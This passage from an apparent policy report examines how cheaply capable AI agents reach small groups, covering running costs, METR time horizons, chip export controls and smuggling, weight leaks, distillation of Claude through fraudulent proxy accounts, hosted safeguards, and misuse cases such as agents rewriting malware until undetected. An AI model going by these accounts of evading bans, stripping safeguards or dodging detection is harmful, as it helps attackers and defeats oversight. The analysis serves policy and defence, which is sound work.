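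The lag has no clear trend. Among the releases Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

### Running it

A downloaded model is useful only on a machine with enough memory to hold it. The 235 billion parameters of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B take up 470 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces the total to about 118 gigabytes, still more memory than most laptops have. The model uses only 22 billion parameters for each *token*, a word or fragment of a word, but the machine has to keep all 235 billion available. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, takes up about 550 gigabytes even when compressed.

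A user without such a machine can pay a company that runs open-weight models and charges by the token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Progress* that the price of this service stays close to the cost of the hardware because anyone can offer it.

They also made one of the most careful estimates of how fast running costs fall. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, for prices from April 2024 to October 2025. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and real software problems. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and then fitted an equation of this form:

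log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

Here *c* is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost for a fixed level of performance, so a *c* of −1.6 means the cost falls about fivefold in a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell five- to tenfold a year. When they included even the models that were poor value, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

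The average covers a wide range of rates. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. For open-weight models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better hardware cut costs by about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms by about 3.2-fold. The 90% confidence interval for the algorithms figure is 1.5 to 6.8.

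Other estimates of the decline are higher, partly because they use the price per token. Epoch AI found that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 at equal performance. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that the price per million tokens at a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.06 in late 2024. But newer models often use more tokens because they "reason" at length before answering. A model that costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much to use. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the cost of the whole test.

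Prices of the newest models have fallen much less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared token prices across market tiers. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, but flagship prices showed no clear downward trend. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. Du's rates are slower than those of Gundlach and colleagues, probably because the models in each tier keep improving, so a buyer in the same tier gets more for the money.

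### A worked example

Long tasks use many tokens because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, and the agent rereads everything so far, then *n* steps use

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Take an invented task of 1,000 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. The agent reads about 500 million tokens, which cost $3,000 at $6 per million. The price and the number of steps are invented, but the total has a precedent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent $3,000 on running a model to get a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

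The same task would cost much less a year or two later, if the measured rates of decline continued:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (lowest performance level) | $3,000 | $1,765 | $1,038 |
| 5-fold | $3,000 | $600 | $120 |
| 10-fold | $3,000 | $300 | $30 |
| 31-fold (highest performance level) | $3,000 | $97 | $3 |

Meanwhile, the best agents move on to longer tasks. A 2,000-step task uses about 2 billion tokens, four times as many as a 1,000-step task, because the agent takes twice as many steps and rereads, on average, twice as much at each one. If the newest model still costs $6 per million tokens, the task costs $12,000. So in one year, the cost of the 1,000-step task falls to between $300 and $600, while the cost of a task at the frontier quadruples. The increase is smaller in practice when developers charge less for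 text a model has already read, or when agents summarise their earlier work.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern. The cost of reaching any given score fell sharply, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to get higher scores. Some runs of the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

A well-funded state or company can therefore buy work that a small armed group cannot afford, but only until the price falls. As with drones, the lower price matters much more to a group that runs a task thousands of times, for instance to defraud many people, than to one that runs it once.

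### Directing the agent

The skill needed to direct an agent is the hardest of the four costs to measure, because no market sets a price for it. The best indirect evidence is the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task that an agent can complete. Someone who can hand over a whole day's work in one instruction needs to know less than someone who has to break it into a hundred small steps.

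METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, and the agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a human.

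Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. METR had warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. With these, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If horizons keep doubling every four months, an open-weight model four months behind the frontier would handle tasks half as long, and one seven months behind, about 30% as long. This assumes that a lag measured on one index also holds for time horizons.

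Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale more than the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a human two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. A rise in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

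An agent's time horizon on clean tasks is a poor guide to its horizon on messy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used index scores to extrapolate a METR-style horizon for the best model of 1 September 2026. At an 80% success rate it came to 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside the company. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff give to agents may be impossible, but the gap is still large enough to matter. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged all of their work than when an automatic check scored it.

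Newsroom America describes the same weakness in the November results. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Time horizons are probably a better guide to an agent's skill at breaking into computers than to its skill at planning violence, because the result of a break-in can be checked, while nobody can test a plan for violence in advance.

Unreliable agents also cost more than their price suggests. If an attempt costs $300 and half of all attempts succeed, each success costs $600 on average if failures are random, but often they aren't. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the mixed third. The user also has to recognise when an attempt has failed, and a failed crime can alert the victim.

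Getting the best results from a model also takes skill. Before each evaluation, METR's staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools and fix faults that would make the model fail for trivial reasons. A newcomer may get worse results from the same model at the same price.

### Will capable models become cheap by default?

Felix Choussat, who has written a series of essays on AI and the spread of weapons, forecasts that AI agents will spread unless governments intervene heavily. Choussat estimates that a dollar buys about three times as much effective compute each year, counting improvements in both chips and algorithms. An AI that matches human experts in scientific reasoning would take at most 10³⁵ operations to train. Choussat expects that a leading laboratory could afford this by the early 2030s, and that the cost will fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade.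 At that rate, a training run that cost $10 billion in 2032 would cost about $4.6 million in 2039.

Cheaper training also means more developers, and any of their models could leak or be released publicly, after which nobody can recall the copies. Choussat compares AI with cryptography. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but consumers did not have computers powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. By the end of the 1990s, cheap computers and the internet had defeated American attempts to control encryption.

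The open-weight lag suggests that general capabilities may become widely available much sooner than the training forecast implies. A small group does not need to spend a few million dollars training a model if a company releases an equally capable one within months. Choussat's schedule matters most if the large developers stop releasing their weights.

There are good reasons to doubt that costs will keep falling smoothly. The most serious concerns algorithms, which supply most of the expected saving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale account for a 2,700-fold gain, and the rest for only about a 2.6-fold gain. Scale-dependent changes deliver their full benefit only in large training runs, so a start-up with a small budget gains much less from them than the overall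 figure suggests.

This may also explain why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. If compute doubled every six months, the 5,000-fold growth in compute that the "secret sauce" study covers took about six years. If the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, efficiency would rise almost 400-fold in that time, compared with the 7.5-fold gain that the study attributes to shared algorithms. In a statistical model, an algorithmic gain that appears only when compute is large can easily be counted as a gain from compute.

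The evidence on running costs also covers a short period. Gundlach and colleagues had 18 months of prices. A 31-fold yearly fall, compounded for three years, would make a task almost 30,000 times cheaper, and no data show the price of a single level of performance falling that far that fast. The evidence is also thin for their software benchmark, the closest of the three to the work of an agent. It had only 21 price observations, so few that the results are consistent with no fall in cost.

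Competition explains part of the fall in prices, but it can reduce profit margins only so far. Prices can also rise. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some older models became more expensive when cheap hosts stopped offering them, and they excluded these increases from the analysis as unrelated to technical progress. A user who depends on an old model would still have to pay more or switch. *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, and a lasting shortage would push prices up.

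Progress could also speed up. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

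Faster research at the leading companies would not necessarily make AI cheaper for everyone else at the same rate. Choussat notes that these companies now publish very little about their methods. If AI systems discover new algorithms and the companies keep them secret, the performance effect will grow stronger, but the access effect will be delayed until someone leaks, releases or independently rediscovers the algorithms.

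## Controls on the supply of AI: chips, model weights and hosted access

Governments and developers can also delay cheap access on purpose. A government can restrict the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A developer can keep a model's weights private, and a company that hosts a model can choose its customers and refuse requests. Of the three, chips are most like weapons because they are physical goods that few companies make and customs officers can seize.

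### American chip controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them too. The United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited H20 imports itself.

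The United States loosened its policy further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these include Nvidia's H200, and exporters must certify that American supply is sufficient, have the chips tested in the United States and check who will use them remotely. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips that China's own factories could produce in 2026.

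A company that cannot import a chip can still rent one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud rental a path of least resistance for buyers under restrictions. Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips for use abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in The Jakarta Post (2026), said this had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, very likely in large numbers. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that such companies need a licence wherever they are, and that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. Data centres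 that already had the chips could keep using them.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 also covers renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers anywhere need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 AI chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Companies that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

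The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

Nvidia's position makes chips much easier to control than fertiliser or drone parts. But the November rule, like an end-user certificate in the arms trade, depends on what the seller knows, and front companies can hide the real customer. The United States can do little to enforce its law once the chips reach China, where selling them is not a crime.

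### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000, three times the 2024 estimate.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up public allegations that chips had left the lawful supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell. For 2024, they used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

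The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The most important guess is that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to hide than a shipment of servers.

Two cases account for 89% of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. If both allegations were wrong, the evidence for smuggling on this scale would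 be much weaker, although the estimate based on dealers would remain.

Customs records provide evidence independent of both cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how customs services classify goods.

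The research group C4ADS (2026) searched public records for individual transactions and found far less. It identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS believes these totals are far too low, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

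Arrests have continued. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over servers allegedly sent to China. Arrests, like fertiliser seizures in Afghanistan, are a poor guide to how much gets through.

Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a smaller markup than young gun owners paid in Chicago. The markup hurts a start-up more than a state-backed laboratory, but a company that has raised billions of dollars can pay it.

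Chinese companies may be getting more US computing power by renting it through cloud services than by smuggling chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

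### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI calculates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

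Export controls probably explain a good part of this gap, but American companies also have far more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

The shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged Chinese laboratories too short of computing power to reach the frontier. Days later, in July 2026, Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind its Claude Fable 5. SemiAnalysis was therefore right that Moonshot would not reach the frontier, but the company was only months behind.

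Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by copying American models (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If Kratsios is right, the model is evidence of poor enforcement, and the case for controls remains intact. Otherwise, it suggests that a determined company can do a great deal with less hardware.

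Chinese companies have also begun to replace American chips. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors (Fortune, 2026). The model performed as well as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. An analyst told Fortune that this would have been inconceivable when the controls began. After official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, according to Epoch AI.

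American restrictions may have hastened China's switch to its own chips. But the Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the looser policy of January 2026 was changing China's push for those chips, so much of the switch might have happened anyway.

The November rule may produce better evidence, because it suddenly changed conditions for companies that depend on rented chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled in the 16 days after the rule took effect. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast comes from a company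 with an interest in the policy and assumes a complete cut-off. Chinese laboratories could instead train at home and use foreign data centres only to run their models.

Researchers could compare the model release dates of companies that had relied on foreign data centres with those of companies, such as Meituan, that trained on domestic chips. The 2022 controls did not allow this comparison because they applied to every Chinese developer at once.

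### Training a model and running one

Chip controls affect a state or a large company far more than they affect a small group that wants to run an existing model. Training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but Amazon Ergo, at about 550 gigabytes when compressed, would fit in the memory of seven H100s. The November rule's threshold is about a hundred times that. A group outside the countries under embargo can legally buy or rent seven chips, or pay a hosting company by the token to run the model.

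Very small purchases also get past the rules where they do apply. Epoch AI's cases include a college student who moved six chips and a Shenzhen merchant who moved 60. These quantities are too small to matter for training a frontier model, but they are enough to run one.

Chip controls can still affect small groups indirectly. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so delaying the training of those models delays when small groups can download them. Suppose each new model is three months behind the frontier when it is released. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows to nine months just before the next release and averages six months. If releases are 12 months apart, the average lag is nine months. Defenders would then have an average of three more months to adapt, provided that no other developer filled the gap with its own release.

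### Model weights: theft and open release

Governments have done much less to control model weights than chips. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for the weights of certain advanced models, but the administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. In practice, the developer decides whether to release a model's weights.

Theft can take that decision away. A 550-gigabyte file takes little more than an hour to send over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection. When looters emptied Libya's missile stores, the missiles were plainly gone, but a company whose weights are copied still has the original and may not notice. People a developer trusts can also leak the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

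Someone who steals model weights still needs chips to run them. For the largest models, that means a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or a hosting company that does not vet its customers. This would not stop a state, but a small armed group would find it simpler to wait for a lawful release of weights than to break into a laboratory.

Lawful releases are frequent, and governments mostly learn what a model can do at about the same time as everyone else. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished testing it on 8 July, 22 days later. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of an American model released in February. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 first and planned to publish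 the weights by 27 July. The American and British testers reported on 23 July, which left up to four days to prepare.

Testing gives defenders information, but neither government could stop a Chinese company from publishing. Preventing publication would take an agreement with China or a decision by the company itself.

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. GLM-5.2's safeguards held up better than those of other Chinese open-weight models against attempts to talk the model out of them, but CAISI noted that users can circumvent the safeguards on any open-weight model they run on their own hardware. GLM-5.2's safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison, and they allowed it to help develop attacks on software, so some dangerous uses needed no circumvention.

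No government can recall a model after its weights are released. Each missile the American programme destroyed left one fewer in the world, but a model can be copied any number of times, so destroying a thousand copies achieves nothing if one survives. A buy-back would fail because sellers could keep a copy. If the developer withdraws the official download and hosting companies stop offering the model, newcomers will find it harder to get, but people who already have the file can keep using and sharing it.

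Unlike a rifle, which needs ammunition, a downloaded model needs only electricity and chips, which people buy for many other purposes. It becomes less useful for cyberattacks over time, because a model from 2026 will lack information about software flaws discovered in 2028, and defenders will have repaired many of the flaws it could exploit. It may stay useful for longer in frauds that depend on fooling people.

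### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer can use it to obtain much of the stronger model's ability without stealing its weights. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Companies can also distil a competitor's model through ordinary hosted access, if they can get accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

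| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive topics |

The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

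The cost of the 16 million exchanges was not an obstacle. It would have been about $800,000, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange and an average price of $10 per million tokens. That is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

How much the copied answers improved the Chinese models is disputed and hard to measure. Anthropic argues that the companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on these answers, so people are wrong to take it as proof that chip controls have failed. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has reasons to favor this explanation. Its account data can show that the copying took place, but measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

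In July 2026 Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Large models take months to train, so answers from Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training, but those stages shape much of a model's skill as an agent.

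If the allegation is true, the detection measures that Anthropic announced in February did not prevent another campaign, and a model available only through hosted access can be partly copied into an open-weight model within weeks, without the original's safeguards.

### Hosted access: identity checks, bans and weaker answers

Unlike arms exporters, a company that hosts a model has a record of every use and can cut off a customer at once. Anthropic says it has built software to detect distillation and coordinated activity across many accounts, and that it shares warning signs with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. It has also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fraudsters had exploited most.

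Account bans work mainly by raising the cost of heavy use. The 16 million exchanges came to about 670 per account. If each fraudulent account cost $20 to set up, the 24,000 accounts cost $480,000. If better detection had closed each account after 67 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 240,000 accounts, costing $4.8 million. Someone who needed only 50 exchanges would not have been affected. Anthropic also found that new accounts soon replaced banned ones, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how many people gave up.

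Single dangerous requests need a different safeguard, one that judges each request by its content. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes such a system. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a powerful model for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The customer still gets an answer, but without the abilities that worried the developer.

Giving flagged users a weaker model does less harm to lawful customers than banning them. In an invented example, a service has a million users, of whom 100 intend serious harm. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous users and 9,999 innocent ones. If the company banned them all, it would lose about 111 lawful customers for each dangerous one. If it gave them a weaker model, the lawful customers would only get worse help on some requests. But some of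 those customers are security researchers who need the strongest model to fix flaws that an attacker would exploit, which is one reason developers sometimes give defenders early access.

Safeguards on hosted models can withhold only capabilities that users cannot get elsewhere. The best public measure of the difference between hosted models and the alternatives comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

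| Model | How users get it | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Download | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted, then download | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | Hosted only | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the last row shows what an attacker could do if those safeguards failed completely. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, the most capable models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

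The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company would be harder to attack. One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. If the true rate is one in ten, an attacker would need ten attempts on average for each success, compared with about one and a half with the best American models. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so at an assumed $1 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost up to $1,000.

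In July 2026, hosted safeguards could therefore deny an attacker a much more reliable tool for breaking into networks, and a set of software attacks that no downloadable model in the test could carry out. If a hosted American model refused a task that Kimi K3 could already do, the user only had to switch models.

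## Misuse of AI agents: demand, deterrence and defence

Most public evidence about misused AI agents comes from threat reports in which companies that host the models describe users who were caught. People who run downloaded models leave no such record, so the reports miss the users whom supply-side controls affect least.

### Who has misused them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. Apart from one distillation case, the offenders used its less powerful models rather than Fable or the Mythos family.

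Criminals who misused AI agents mostly stole data and demanded money. In 2025 extortionists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. In 2026 Anthropic stopped several people whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for threatening to publish stolen data. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That person then collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, using AI agents for nearly all the work.

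States used agents for espionage. One operator, whom Anthropic's evidence links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. Agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's tools and, if so, rewrote the tools until they went undetected. The operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

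Some cases fit neither group neatly. CyberScoop mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation to produce software attacks.

Armed groups are almost absent from Anthropic's account of misuse, which lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) links cases of spying, weapons software and distillation to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The Houthis could be behind a case from Yemen, but a link to the country doesn't show who the operator was. Armed groups may have little use for agents so far, or they may use downloaded models that no company monitors.

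### How much the agents added

Anthropic calls the effect that AI adds *uplift* and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. These judgements are investigators' estimates, with no comparison group of similar offenders working without AI. ShinyHunters and Midnight Blizzard were accomplished before they had agents, so their uplift was mainly greater speed and more victims.

Less skilled people may have gained more. Anthropic reports that several unconnected criminals and a lone activist with stolen access keys each kept up campaigns against many victims. It believes that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. If that is right, agents have reduced the largest part of the full cost of use, which is skilled labour. But the company is judging the effect of its own product, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

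*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

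Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The score adds its three parts, so an account can score highly without a known victim. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most offenders used AI to write software, and only a minority had it carry out the intrusion. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malicious software, before an attack. The 54 accounts (6.5%) that used it to move through a network after breaking in had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

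The account with the top score of 100 belonged to that minority. A suspected state-sponsored group used it to attack government and infrastructure targets in several countries with Claude Code, in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 recognised attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out because it had built software that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack and choose its own next steps.

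Government tests measure ability rather than crime. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. An offender who lacks a target, a way to collect a ransom or the nerve to continue will gain less from the model than the test suggests.

### Who crosses the threshold

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, set out a cost-benefit model of what happens to misuse when fine-tuning gets cheaper. They consider only people who already want to cause harm. Each has a net benefit from an attack:

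Net benefit = value of the attack to the attacker − cost of carrying it out

People attack if their net benefit, the value of the attack to them minus its cost, is positive. Chan and colleagues assume that the value depends on motives that cheaper AI does not change. AI can lower the cost by coaching the attacker, or raise it by helping the police or an intelligence service to watch, stop or punish the attacker. If the net effect is to lower the cost, everyone's net benefit rises, and people whose net benefit was just below zero will attack.

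In an invented example, 1,000 people want to commit a certain crime, but their net benefits are spread evenly between −$100,000 and zero, so nobody commits it. If AI cuts each person's cost by $5,000, 50 of them commit the crime. If AI also helps the police enough to add $3,000 to each person's expected cost, only 20 do. If all 1,000 had net benefits below −$50,000 to begin with, nobody would commit it in either case. The effect of lower costs therefore depends on how many people are already close to acting. Many people are probably close to committing fraud, and very few to committing mass killing.

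Chan and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders. To deter an attack, a state must identify the attacker and impose a penalty. They argue that identification fails mostly because there are too few sensors in the right places, which cheaper models cannot fix. They also argue that borders limit punishment more than a lack of information does. Their main example is a chemical attack by a small group, though they note that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for carrying one out.

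The argument is weaker for computer intrusions, because defenders already hold the records and program code that a cheap model could search. Chan and colleagues accept that attacks could become more frequent while total harm falls. If attacks rose by 20% but better defences cut the success rate from 10% to 6%, the number of successful attacks would fall by 28%. They treat the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

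### Deterrence and attribution

A threat of punishment is part of the attacker's cost:

Expected penalty = chance of identification × chance of punishment once identified × size of the penalty

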